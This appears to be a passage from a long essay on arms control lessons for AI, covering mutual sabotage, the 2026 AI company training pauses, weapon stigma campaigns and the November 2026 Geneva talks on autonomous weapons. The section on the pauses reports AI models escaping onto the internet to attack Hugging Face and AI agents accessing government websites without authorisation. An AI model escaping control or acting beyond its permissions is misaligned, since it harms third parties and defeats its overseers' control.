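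Such restraint would still depend on each side knowing what the other is doing. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), the arrangement is stable only if each side can see the other's projects well enough and can sabotage them. A dangerous training run is harder to detect than a gas attack, which its victims can hardly miss, because the run becomes dangerous gradually and inside a guarded building. *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends making data centres more transparent, building them far from cities and announcing in advance which acts would bring which response. It also lists defining those thresholds among the problems that have no purely technical solution.

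*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* cites as precedents Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear work, American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme, and American cyberattacks on North Korea's. These cases show that states do sabotage dangerous projects, although North Korea still acquired nuclear weapons. None of them involved two powers holding back for fear of each other.

*Against racing to AGI* raises two further objections. One is that sabotage could escalate into war, although Hendrycks and colleagues treat physical attacks as a last resort. The other is that covert sabotage and cyberattacks could stop working if AI improves surveillance and computer security, leaving only missile strikes. A state would then have to choose between bombing a nuclear-armed rival and letting its AI project continue, and the rival might doubt that the state would bomb it.

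Threats of sabotage also lack Schelling's promise. A state that stops its own project wants assurance that a rival that is ahead will not exploit its lead. *Demonstrating Restraint* considers a speculative remedy in which important American assets, such as AI systems or weapons, would automatically lock or degrade if there were credible evidence that the United States had struck first. The United States could evade this by training new systems without the mechanism, so the penalty would also have to apply if such training were detected, which again requires someone able to detect it.

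### The pauses of 2026

Several AI companies slowed down in 2026 without waiting for an agreement. In July, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,386 AI company employees, had described the intense pressure on each company and country not to slow down alone, which made such a step unlikely. The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to make a joint slowdown possible.

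That month, models that OpenAI was testing escaped onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 18 August OpenAI announced a pause in some reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and reward. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the whole field would have to coordinate but that OpenAI "will act unilaterally in the meantime" (ABC News, *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack*, 2026). According to the Chinese business site Yicai, the pause had lasted two weeks and some of the work had already resumed, though the largest planned run remained on hold (刘, *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, 2026). Altman still expected to release a new model soon.

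*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest laboratories endorsed slower development within nine hours of one another on 12 September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, set out a three-step plan but committed the company unconditionally to only one step, giving outside evaluators the access that employees have. Limits on the pace of progress would require coordination, first among companies in democracies and then with authoritarian governments. Sam Altman said that OpenAI would admit evaluators too (ABC News, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, 2026). OpenAI had matched Anthropic's commitment within days, but that commitment did not require either company to stop training.

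OpenAI paused again that month after its AI agents accessed government websites without authorisation. This time it stopped training its most advanced models and said it would resume only with additional safeguards. Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that the company also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become more persistent at completing tasks but did not meet the company's standard for avoiding unauthorised actions. According to OpenAI's November account, *Managing frontier AI risk*, the pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October.

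On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks, until January. No incident had prompted the delay. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage in which Amodei calls six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

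The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated a much smaller effect on the technology. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives a median delay of two to three days in the arrival of dangerous capabilities, but considers this estimate slightly too low. The delay is short because Anthropic's research continues while the training run waits. Amodei's claim can also be true, since a company may fall six weeks behind its competitors with almost no delay to the field as a whole.

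Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on improving later ones. Using the AI Futures Project's model, Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly everything, by 37 days, and a 60-day wait would delay it by 126. The delays are short because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had hoped in his September essay to gain a year or two. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström, a critic of the AI race, called the 14-day offer inadequate and likened it to slowing a car from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in fog near a cliff.

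These pauses are weak evidence about reciprocity, because neither company made its pause depend on what its rivals did. OpenAI resumed when it was satisfied with its own safeguards, and Anthropic set its own standard. A competitor lost nothing by continuing to train. The pauses do show that both companies would stop part of their work for a few weeks without a matching commitment from rivals. But outsiders had trouble judging why the companies paused, and readers of both announcements asked whether the company was presenting a technical setback or a normal gap between training runs as caution.

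Roger Dearnaley, a reader of Amodei's announcement, explained why a cautious company might refuse to stop alone. Suppose the company believes that AI has an 80 per cent chance of turning out well under its own lead, and 60 per cent under a less careful rival's. Stopping then makes a bad outcome more likely unless the rival stops too. Every company that considers itself the most careful can reason this way.

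Lifland proposes that the United States pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China insisted on racing, American developers would resume, as slowly as they could without losing. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because an authoritarian state might build the technology first. By Amodei's estimate, American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so a pause that China ignored could quickly use up much of that lead.

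## Stigma and the campaigns that build it

In 1945 the United States had little to fear from Japanese gas, yet it never used its own. Part of the reason may have been stigma, a shared judgement that using or holding a weapon is disgraceful, whatever its military value. Stigma matters to arms control because it could restrain a state even when the enemy cannot retaliate.

Few weapons carry a stigma, and cruelty alone does not explain which ones do. Artillery killed many times more soldiers in the First World War than gas did, often horribly, but artillery carries no stigma.

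### How gas became disgraceful

The political scientist Richard Price (1995) argues in *A Genealogy of the Chemical Weapons Taboo* that the taboo grew out of particular political events and might never have formed. In his view, neither the cruelty of gas nor its military failings can explain its reputation.

Poison was stigmatized long before gas became a weapon. Ancient Hindu law forbade poisoned arrows, and in 1675 France and the Holy Roman Empire agreed not to use poisoned bullets. Poison lets a weak person kill a strong one by stealth, so rulers who owed their position to open combat had good reason to despise it. Opponents of gas could draw on this stigma by classing gas as a poison.

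Delegates at The Hague condemned gas shells in 1899, when no army had a useful one, so they gave up little by banning them. The American naval officer Alfred Thayer Mahan objected that suffocating soldiers was no crueller than sinking a ship at night and drowning its crew. Mahan had a point, but most of the other delegates voted for the ban anyway. The armies of the First World War then broke it. Price thinks the ban still mattered because it had marked gas as a separate kind of weapon whose use needed an excuse. Nobody had done this for high explosives or flamethrowers.

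After the First World War, chemical companies and army chemists in the United States exaggerated what gas could do to protect their budgets, which made the public more afraid of it. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 declared that the opinion of the "civilised world" had justly condemned gas. That wording left room for exceptions, since some European governments felt less shame about gassing people they did not consider civilised. Italy's gas attacks on Ethiopia fit this pattern.

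### Survey experiments on weapon norms

Price's history explains how gas came to be singled out, but not how much stigma contributed to restraint beyond gas's low military value and the fear of retaliation. Survey experiments can separate these influences because researchers can invent a scenario and change one feature at a time.

In *Atomic Aversion* (2013), Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans to choose between a nuclear and a conventional strike on a terrorist group's weapons laboratory. When both strikes had a 90 per cent chance of success, about 19 per cent of respondents preferred the nuclear one. When the conventional strike's chance fell to 45 per cent, about half did.

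In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017), Sagan and Valentino asked Americans to imagine a war in which the United States could either invade Iran and lose 20,000 soldiers, or bomb a city and kill 100,000 civilians. About 56 per cent preferred the bombing if it was nuclear, and about 67 per cent if it was conventional. Because the death tolls were the same, the 11-point gap is a rough measure of the stigma on nuclear weapons themselves, and it is small compared with the majority who preferred bombing the city in either case.

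People may also condemn a weapon only because they think they should. Christopher Blair, Jonathan Chu and Joshua Schwartz (2022) tested this with list experiments in *The Two Faces of Opposition to Chemical Weapons*. In a list experiment, one group of respondents sees a list of policies, and each person reports only how many they support. A second group sees the same list with the use of chemical weapons added. Nobody reveals an opinion on any single item, but the difference between the two groups' averages estimates the share who support using chemical weapons. If the averages are 1.8 and 2.0, for example, that share is about 20 per cent. The researchers compared this estimate with the answers to a direct question and found, across three experiments, that between 10 and 17 per cent of Americans were concealing their support.

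People conceal an opinion only if they expect others to disapprove, so the result confirms that gas carries a stigma. It also means that some of the stated opposition is insincere, and a leader who decided to use gas might meet less resistance than ordinary polls suggest. But the respondents were all Americans imagining a war, and officials in a real one may think differently.

### The campaign against landmines

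Landmines are the best case for studying how people deliberately create a stigma, because in 1990 almost every army used them without embarrassment. An antipersonnel mine explodes when someone steps on it or touches a tripwire, and it can stay live for decades. *Regulating new tools of warfare*, a study by the Canadian peace research group Project Ploughshares, describes how slowly the law came to restrict mines. The Geneva Conventions of 1949 dealt only with who should clear them after a war. States first restricted their use in 1980, in a protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW).

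When states met in 1995 and 1996 to strengthen that protocol, any one of them could block a decision. They agreed on better rules for marking minefields and on self-destruct devices for some mines, but not on a ban. Natalie Nunn, a lawyer, writes in the Lieber Institute's *How Lessons Learned from the CCW Can Help Guide the Regulation* (2026) that waiting for consensus there can mean accepting "the least ambitious outcome that the most reluctant States will tolerate".

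Six non-governmental organisations founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in 1992. Its members introduced diplomats and journalists to people who had lost limbs to mines. In January 1997 Diana, Princess of Wales, walked through a partly cleared minefield in Angola in front of television cameras.

Price also studied this campaign, in *Reversing the Gun Sights* (1998). Campaigners linked mines to prohibitions that people already accepted, especially the rule against weapons that cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians, and compared them with poison gas. They also reversed the burden of proof by asking armies, which had never had to justify mines, to show that the military benefit was worth the harm. The International Committee of the Red Cross concluded in a 1996 study of 26 conflicts that mines had rarely made much difference to the outcome. The campaign therefore attacked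 the perceived military value of mines as well as their morality.

In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa in just over a year to sign a total ban on antipersonnel mines. The willing states negotiated it outside the CCW, where no single government could block them. They refused a US request for an exception for Korea. In December 1997, 122 states signed the treaty. It bans the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of these mines and makes no exception for mines that destroy themselves, so armies could not claim that their mines were an acceptable kind.

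### What the landmine ban changed

More than fifty states once made antipersonnel mines. Landmine Monitor (2025), the campaign's annual survey, lists 12 that still make them or have not ruled out making them. Of these, only India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea appear to be producing or developing them. Governments have almost stopped trading them openly. Ninety-four treaty members have destroyed their stocks, although Greece and Ukraine missed their deadlines by many years.

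Some states that never joined the mine ban treaty also changed their behaviour. American forces laid 117,634 antipersonnel mines in Iraq and Kuwait in 1991, according to FCNL's *Understanding Landmines*, a briefing from a Quaker lobbying group, and have not laid them on a large scale since. In 2022 President Biden gave up their use everywhere except the Korean Peninsula. This is some of the best evidence that stigma puts pressure on states outside a treaty. But the United States could also do without mines more easily than most countries, because its aircraft and guided weapons could do much of the same work.

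The ban has had less effect on armed groups, which can build mines from cheap parts. Landmine Monitor found that such groups had used mines in ten member states since mid-2024. In 2024, improvised mines caused 2,077 casualties, more than any other type of device.

The worldwide casualty count fell below 4,000 in 2013 but has since risen. ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) reports that the 2026 edition of the Monitor recorded 6,929 people killed or injured in 2025, the most since 2020. About 84 per cent were civilians. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) attributes the toll partly to new use and production of landmines.

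The latest increase, however, is weak evidence that the ban is failing. The count includes casualties from unexploded shells and bombs, and from mines that soldiers laid long ago. In Syria, where civilians were returning home after the fall of the Assad government, casualties rose from 1,015 in 2024 to 1,602 in 2025. This rise accounts for about nine-tenths of the worldwide increase. In Myanmar, where both sides in the civil war are laying mines, casualties fell slightly but remained the highest of any country. The rise in casualties from factory-made antipersonnel mines is more worrying. They tripled between 2020 and 2024, to 1,540, according to the 2025 edition.

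### The withdrawals

Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the Mine Ban Treaty in December 2025, and Finland and Poland followed early in 2026. The Arms Control Association's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* describes this as the largest number of exits from a humanitarian disarmament treaty. All five governments cited the threat from Russia.

Finland, Poland and the Baltic states want to acquire mines as well as have the legal right to them. Overton (2026), in *Finland's plan to acquire one million landmines threatens to reverse decades*, criticises the Finnish purchase as a danger to civilians. Euronews' *Nach Jahrzehnten des Verbots* (2026) reports that Finland and Poland plan to manufacture millions of mines. The Baltic states intend to build up new stocks, according to FCNL.

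Ukraine could not leave in the same way, because a member that gives notice during a war remains subject to the treaty until the war ends. Instead, it announced on 21 July 2025 that it would suspend its obligations. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2025) calls the suspension unlawful because the treaty has no provision for one, and notes that several members objected. The Monitor has found that Ukraine, like Russia, now uses mines in the war.

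American policy moved in the same direction. The Biden administration sent antipersonnel mines to Ukraine in late 2024, breaking a 1992 export moratorium. On 2 December 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cancelled Biden's restrictions in a memorandum from the Pentagon, now called the Department of War (2025). He called mines a "force multiplier" that lets a defending army protect its flanks and steer attackers into its fire with fewer soldiers. Commanders may now use them anywhere in the world in major operations or other exceptional circumstances.

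Hegseth kept one restriction, which is that every mine American forces use must destroy itself within 30 days and have a backup that deactivates it. FCNL disputes that this makes mines safe, citing a government audit that found such mines failed in the Gulf War at 150 times the rate the Pentagon had reported.

The memorandum set an interim policy, with recommendations for a permanent one due within 90 days. In March 2026, photographs from a residential area near Shiraz, Iran, showed what munitions experts identified as American mines scattered by an aircraft (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). These were anti-tank mines, which the treaty does not cover. The following month, Human Rights Watch asked in its *Letter to Secretary Hegseth on US Landmines in Iran* (2026) whether American forces had also dropped antipersonnel mines and what the current policy was.

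### Cluster munitions

The treaty on cluster munitions copied the Ottawa method and has come under similar pressure. A cluster munition opens in the air and scatters dozens or hundreds of bomblets, many of which fail to explode and then act like mines. Israel scattered large numbers of them over southern Lebanon in the last days of its 2006 war with Hezbollah, and the civilians injured after the ceasefire became the campaign's visible victims.

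The CCW again failed to agree on a ban, so in 2007 Norway began separate negotiations, the Oslo process. Wan and colleagues identify four ways it differed from the CCW, which works by consensus. States had to accept the goal before they could take part, a two-year deadline prevented delay, a vote could settle disagreements, and campaigners sat in the room with governments. The process produced the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions. Cluster Munition Monitor (2025) counts 111 members and 12 states that have signed but not ratified.

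For some years the stigma also appeared to influence countries outside the treaty. The United States last used cluster munitions in a strike in 2009, and in 2020 Israel announced that its last known manufacturer had stopped making them. That changed when Russia invaded Ukraine. Both countries, neither of them a member of the treaty, used cluster munitions, and the United States announced at least seven transfers to Ukraine between July 2023 and October 2024.

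Lithuania left the convention on 6 March 2025, the first state to do so, saying it wanted to keep every defensive option against Russia. According to Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions* (2025), at least 47 countries condemned the decision. That September, no other member was known to be considering withdrawal, a researcher said at UN Geneva's *UNIDIR Press conference on Cluster Munitions* (2025). This is only limited reassurance, because Estonia, Latvia, Finland and Poland had never joined.

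Production has also resumed. The National's *Wars in Ukraine and Middle East fuel casualties from cluster munitions* (2026) reports that Israel has a three-year contract to make cluster munitions for the United States. In August 2026 the State Department told Congress that it planned to deliver nearly 50,000 American-made munitions of this type abroad, according to Handicap International's *Streubomben Monitor 2026 Major Findings* (2026).

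American officials still treat cluster munitions as disgraceful when an enemy uses them. In March 2026 Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the Middle East, condemned Iran for using an "inherently indiscriminate type of munition". Human Rights Watch's *US Central Command Contradicts Cluster Munition Policy* (2026) notes that the Pentagon had reportedly just signed a deal worth at least $210 million to buy cluster munitions.

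Cluster munitions killed or injured at least 1,063 people in 2025, 927 of them in Ukraine (Mines Action Canada, 2026). That was an increase of nearly 240 per cent over the previous year, according to the mine-clearance charity MAG (2026). Attacks caused 946 of the casualties and old bomblets caused 117, so these figures, unlike those for mines, mostly reflect current fighting.

### Whether the stigma failed

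One could conclude from these reversals that stigma lasts only until a weapon seems necessary, or one could give more weight to how many states stayed. The landmine treaty had 166 members before the exits and has 162 now, because five states left and Lebanon joined.

The membership total makes the mine ban treaty look stronger than it is, because most members do not expect an invasion and give up little by staying. The members bordering Russia are a harder test. Not counting Belarus, Russia's ally, there were seven: Norway, Finland, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Ukraine. Five have left, Ukraine has suspended the treaty, and only Norway still accepts all its obligations. Norway's foreign minister, Espen Barth Eide, argued in 2025 that weakening the commitment would reduce the stigma and make it easier for warring parties elsewhere to use mines again. But Norway also had less use for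 mines than the others, because its border with Russia is short and lies in the Arctic.

For states that feel threatened, the first reading is largely right. It also fits the surveys, in which support for a nuclear strike rose with its military advantage. Campaigners had persuaded governments that mines were cruel and of little use. In 2023, Russian minefields helped to stop Ukraine's counteroffensive, which made it much harder to believe that mines were of little use. Governments changed their policy for that reason, and not because they had decided that mines were humane.

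The stigma still affects how states behave when they return to the weapon. The five governments gave formal notice and defended their decision in public. Cambodia denies Thailand's accusation that it laid mines on their shared border. Hegseth lifted other limits but kept the ban on mines that never switch themselves off. The treaty also slows a return to mines, because countries that destroyed their stocks now have to buy or build new ones.

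Nunn argues that bans work better before armies depend on a weapon, as with blinding lasers, than after decades of use, as with mines. This is plausible, but no army has yet fought a war in which blinding lasers seemed essential, so the laser ban has never faced the kind of pressure that led several states bordering Russia to leave the landmine treaty.

### The campaign against killer robots

The campaign against autonomous weapons is an attempt to create a stigma early. Human Rights Watch and other groups founded the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in 2012, and several of its leaders had campaigned against landmines. Its name was memorable, and it drew on an old moral idea that only a person should decide to take a life. Ipsos polled people in 28 countries for the campaign around the end of 2020 and found that 62 per cent opposed the use of such weapons and 21 per cent supported it.

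This opposition may be as conditional as the aversion to nuclear weapons. In *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate*, Michael Horowitz (2016) gave groups of Americans different facts about autonomous weapons before asking for their views. Support rose among those who read that the weapons would protect American troops, or that other countries were developing them. A government that wanted the weapons would probably make those arguments.

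Victims of AI weapons are harder to identify than victims of landmines. Someone who has lost a leg to a mine is plainly a victim of mines, but a person killed by an autonomous drone looks no different from one killed by a piloted drone. Even the deaths at the school in Minab are hard to blame on AI, since the likely error was an outdated record. Project Ploughshares adds that new military technologies are hard to present as weapons because they are abstract and have many civilian uses.

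Companies may be easier to shame than armies, because they have to recruit staff who can work elsewhere. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against the company's work on Maven, the Pentagon's project to analyse drone footage with AI. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons. Palantir and other contractors took over the work, and Maven later helped select targets in Iran. Google dropped its promise in February 2025. The protest changed one company's conduct for seven years but had little visible effect on what the military could buy.

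Wan and colleagues suggest that supporters of a ban leave the Geneva talks, where consensus again gives every state a veto, and repeat the Oslo process. Judging by the cluster munitions treaty, many states would probably join, and the leading military powers would stay out but face some embarrassment.

### The call to ban superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, published its *Statement on Superintelligence*. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can do it safely and the public strongly supports it. More than 100,000 people signed, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Prince Harry, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump.

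The institute also polled 2,000 American adults. Some 64 per cent thought that nobody should develop superhuman AI, either ever or until it was proven safe and controllable. Only 5 per cent favoured fast development with little regulation. The institute wants a ban and chose the questions, but other polls that year also found support for caution. Gallup found that 80 per cent of Americans wanted rules on AI safety and data security even if they slowed development.

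People can hold these views and still see nothing shameful in AI. In a June 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 50 per cent of Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and 10 per cent were more excited than concerned. In the same survey, 62 per cent said they interacted with AI at least several times a week. More than a billion people worldwide now use it. Very few voters had ever owned a landmine or expected to need one, so they gave up nothing by condemning mines. To stigmatise AI as a whole, people would have to condemn something they and their employers rely on.

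### A stigma on one act

Stigmatizing a particular use of a technology, rather than the technology itself, may be a way around this problem. Chlorine, which Germany released at Ypres, also disinfects drinking water, and the stigma applies only to gassing people with it.

Some acts involving AI already carry this narrow kind of stigma. One is making sexual images of real people without their consent. In May 2025 the United States made it a federal crime to publish such images, whether real or AI-generated. The victims were identifiable, the act was a kind of abuse that people already condemned, and the law did not restrict other image generators. This example does not prove that stigma would restrain a state, because no government needed those images for its defence.

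Among military uses of AI, letting a machine decide to launch nuclear weapons is the most promising candidate for stigma. People can easily picture it, no large industry depends on it, and most nuclear powers would lose little by renouncing it. A weapon that chooses human targets on its own is also easy to picture, but armies facing jammed communications have a reason to want one, just as Finland has a reason to want mines.

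Stigma would be harder to attach to training a frontier model. A compute cap forbids training runs that look just like permitted ones except in scale, and few people feel disgust at a number of calculations. "Superintelligence" is a better name for campaigners, but developers use it with pride, as Meta did in 2025 when it named its new AI division Meta Superintelligence Labs. There are also no victims yet, and if the danger is losing control of such a system, waiting for victims would defeat the purpose of the ban. The campaign against blinding lasers succeeded without victims because anyone can imagine going blind, but it had an easier task, since no army had come to depend on the weapon.

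## Rules simple enough to follow in war

In the Second World War, Britain and Germany did not use gas on each other, but within about a year they had broken their promises to spare merchant crews and people living in cities. Each could retaliate in all three cases, so fear of reprisal does not explain the difference. Part of the reason is that gas was less useful to them than submarines and bombers. The rule on gas was also much easier to follow in combat.

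Thomas Schelling argued that enemies who can barely communicate will keep only to limits that both recognise without discussion. "No gas" is such a limit. "Gas only against soldiers" would leave each side to decide how close to a village the soldiers may be, which chemicals are allowed, and who is to blame if the wind changes, and each would decide in its own favour. A commander who had gassed a trench could go on to gas the supply depot behind it and then the town around the depot, without any one step clearly breaking the rule. Under a complete ban, everyone from gunner to general knows that the first gas shell breaks the rule.

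A complete ban is also harder to break by accident than a limit on targets. A pilot aiming high explosive at a factory may hit houses instead, but can't drop gas unless someone has loaded it onto the plane.

Tear gas was the weak point of the rule against chemical weapons. The United States used it in Vietnam, and the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention later banned it as a method of warfare but still allowed police to use it. Soldiers in a cloud of gas cannot quickly tell an irritant from a lethal agent, so an army that used tear gas could easily provoke retaliation with a lethal one.

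### Submarines and merchant crews

The London Protocol of 1936 barred submarines from sinking a merchant ship before putting its passengers and crew in a place of safety, unless the ship resisted or refused to stop. Lifeboats counted as a place of safety only if the weather was calm enough and land or another vessel was near. Germany, Britain, the United States and Japan all accepted this rule, which had long applied to surface warships.

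A cruiser could obey the rule without much danger, but a submarine relied on staying hidden. On the surface it was slow, and so thinly built that one shell could stop it from diving. It also had no room for a merchant crew and no sailors to spare to take a captured ship into port. In the First World War, Britain had exploited the submarine's weakness on the surface by hiding guns on merchant ships, whose crews waited for a submarine to surface and then opened fire.

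German submarine captains began the Second World War under orders to follow the rule. On the first evening of the war with Britain, one of them sank the liner *Athenia*, apparently mistaking it for an armed ship, and killed more than 110 people. Britain armed its merchant ships and told them to report submarines by radio, so a captain who gave warning could expect aircraft or a destroyer to arrive. Germany then relaxed its orders in stages. In September 1939 it let captains sink ships that used their radios, and in October it let them attack enemy merchant ships without warning. By August 1940 they could sink almost any ship in a wide zone around Britain.

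In September 1942 a German submarine sank the *Laconia*. The submarine's crew found that the ship had been carrying Italian prisoners and began to rescue survivors. Their captain broadcast his position and promised not to attack ships that came to help. An American bomber attacked the submarine anyway, and Admiral Karl Dönitz ordered his crews to stop rescuing people.

The United States skipped these stages and ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor. The judges at Nuremberg found that Dönitz had broken the 1936 rule, but they did not base any of his sentence on those violations, partly because Britain and the United States had done much the same.

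The rule's wording was clear enough, but a captain who obeyed it risked the submarine and everyone aboard. Scharre and Lamberth conclude that states restrained themselves at first, then stopped once they met these practical difficulties in war.

### Bombing cities

The Hague rules of 1907 forbade the bombardment of "undefended" towns. The term made sense for an army, which could march into an undefended town, but nobody could say whether a few anti-aircraft guns made a city far behind the front "defended."

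On 1 September 1939 Franklin Roosevelt asked the warring governments not to bomb civilians, and Britain, France and Germany agreed if their enemies did the same. Germany bombed Warsaw that month and argued that the city was defended. Restraint between Germany and the Western powers lasted through the winter, until a series of errors and reprisals ended it.

On 10 May 1940 German aircraft lost their way and bombed the German city of Freiburg, killing 57 people. Germany blamed the Allies. Four days later German bombers burned the centre of Rotterdam while Dutch officers were negotiating its surrender. Early reports put the dead at 30,000, more than thirty times the true figure. The next day the British government allowed its bombers to attack industry in the Ruhr. On the night of 24 August German crews looking for targets outside London dropped bombs on the city. Britain bombed Berlin the following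 night, and on 7 September Germany began its sustained bombing of London.

Even a government that wanted to hit only factories could not do so. Bombers that flew by day suffered heavy losses, and at night their crews could not find their targets. In August 1941 a British civil servant, David Butt, compared crews' reports with photographs from their raids. Of the aircraft whose crews believed they had attacked the target, about one in three had come within five miles of it. Over the hazy Ruhr, the figure was about one in ten. Britain had few other ways to attack Germany, so it could either give up bombing or aim at something big enough to hit. In February 1942 it ordered its bombers to concentrate on the morale of German civilians, especially industrial workers.

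More accurate bombing has since removed part of this problem. An air force with guided bombs can spare a city if it wants to, so a rule that states could not keep in 1940 may become workable later.

### Blinding lasers and incendiary weapons

The protocol on blinding lasers, which states adopted in October 1995, forbids the use of laser weapons "specifically designed, as their sole combat function or as one of their ...", to cause permanent blindness to the naked eye or to an eye behind ordinary glasses. It also forbids giving such weapons to anyone else. The protocol defines permanent blindness as an irreversible loss of sight that leaves a person with vision worse than 20/200 on an eye chart.

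The protocol allows armies almost every other use of lasers. They can measure distances, guide bombs, and burn out the sensors of enemy tanks. If one of these uses blinds someone as a side effect, the army has not broken the ban, although it must take precautions. Lasers that dazzle people temporarily are also lawful. A soldier can therefore follow the protocol without giving up any equipment the army already relies on.

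The protocol came just in time, as a Chinese company was already advertising a laser that could injure eyes from kilometres away, and the American army was developing one that a soldier could carry. The United States cancelled its own laser around the time of the negotiations. By May 2026 the protocol had 111 parties, according to *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report from 日本時事新聞.

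The 1980 protocol on incendiary weapons belongs to the same convention but has worked less well. It covers munitions "primarily designed" to set fire to things or burn people, and leaves out those that burn only incidentally, such as flares and smoke shells. White phosphorus catches fire on contact with air and can burn through flesh to the bone. But armies also use it to make smoke, so they can class a shell full of it as a smoke shell and avoid the protocol's limits on using incendiaries near civilians. Those limits also forbid dropping incendiary weapons from aircraft on a military target among civilians, but allow firing them from the ground at one that is clearly separated from the civilians around it.

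Natalie Nunn, writing for the Lieber Institute, concludes that rules should depend on what a weapon does, because states can argue endlessly about what it is for. The laser protocol only partly supports this, since it too refers to a weapon's design. But it avoids the worst of the problem by covering lasers designed to blind people as their only combat function "or as one of" several, so an army cannot excuse such a laser by pointing to its other functions. The incendiary protocol, by contrast, exempts a shell that both makes smoke and burns people if smoke is its main purpose.

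### Defining autonomous weapons

For more than ten years, governments discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva could not agree on what counted as one. In September 2026 a group of government experts settled on a description. It covers a combination of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and attack targets without an operator intervening. It excludes cases where the people planning or carrying out the attack choose the particular targets and the timing.

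Some delegations had wanted the description to depend on a system's purpose or primary function, as the incendiary protocol's definition does, but the group did not accept this. In a United Nations transcript of the group's last day, the chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, said that "what matters is what a system is capable of doing". The chair also explained that officers who pick out a particular tank formation and send a weapon against it have chosen the targets, but if they send the weapon to attack tanks in general and it finds its own, it falls under the description.

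A description this broad cannot also serve as the list of what to ban. It probably covers the automatic guns that warships have carried since about 1980 to shoot down missiles that arrive too fast for a person to react. States would therefore need a second line between the autonomous weapons they ban and those they only regulate.

Many governments want human control to be that line. The experts agreed that states should operate these weapons under a responsible human command, limit the types of target and the area and duration of an attack, and be able to switch the weapon off where feasible. But control comes in degrees, as "some gas" does. One officer may approve every shot while another supervises a hundred drones for an afternoon, and both can call it control. Türkiye accepted the text on the understanding that it does not require constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use.

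The strictest version, in which a person approves each attack, would resemble the submarine rule. An enemy could jam the radio link between the operator and the weapon, or use it to locate the operator. An army that obeyed would accept a danger that its enemy could avoid by cheating.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has suggested two simpler rules in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). The first would ban autonomous weapons triggered by a person's "presence, proximity or contact", a phrase that also appears in the landmine treaty's definition of a mine. The second would allow the remaining autonomous weapons to attack only things that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks, radars and warships. A tank is military however it is being used, whereas a bus that carried soldiers in the morning may carry civilians by the afternoon.

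These rules are closer in simplicity to "no gas". A programmer can build them into a weapon, warships could keep their anti-missile guns, and no commander has to judge how much control is enough. The rules would disadvantage armies that want drones to hunt soldiers after the enemy has jammed the radio link. Earlier drafts of the experts' text limited targets to military objects, but the group removed that limit, and it never adopted the ban on targeting people.

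### The Geneva conference of November 2026

The experts' text went to a CCW review conference held from 16 to 20 November. There were three proposals for the next step. One came from Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). Another came from Elmer Schialer of Peru, who chaired the committee responsible (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*), and the third came from the United States.

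| Proposal | Result | Deadline | Meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven states | Draft of a binding protocol | 2027 | 25 days in 2027 |
| Schialer | Draft of a binding protocol | 2028 | 15 days a year |
| United States | Non-binding document | First version by end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
| Adopted decision | An "instrument" whose legal status remains open | Report in 2028 | 10 days a year |

Most governments wanted a binding treaty. On 29 October a committee of the UN General Assembly voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call on the CCW's members to move to negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and China abstained. Halfway through the conference, the campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 supporters among the governments concerned (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). Edwards (2026), in *US will say "no"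 to global ban on killer robots*, gives the campaign's worldwide count as 130, with about a dozen opposed.

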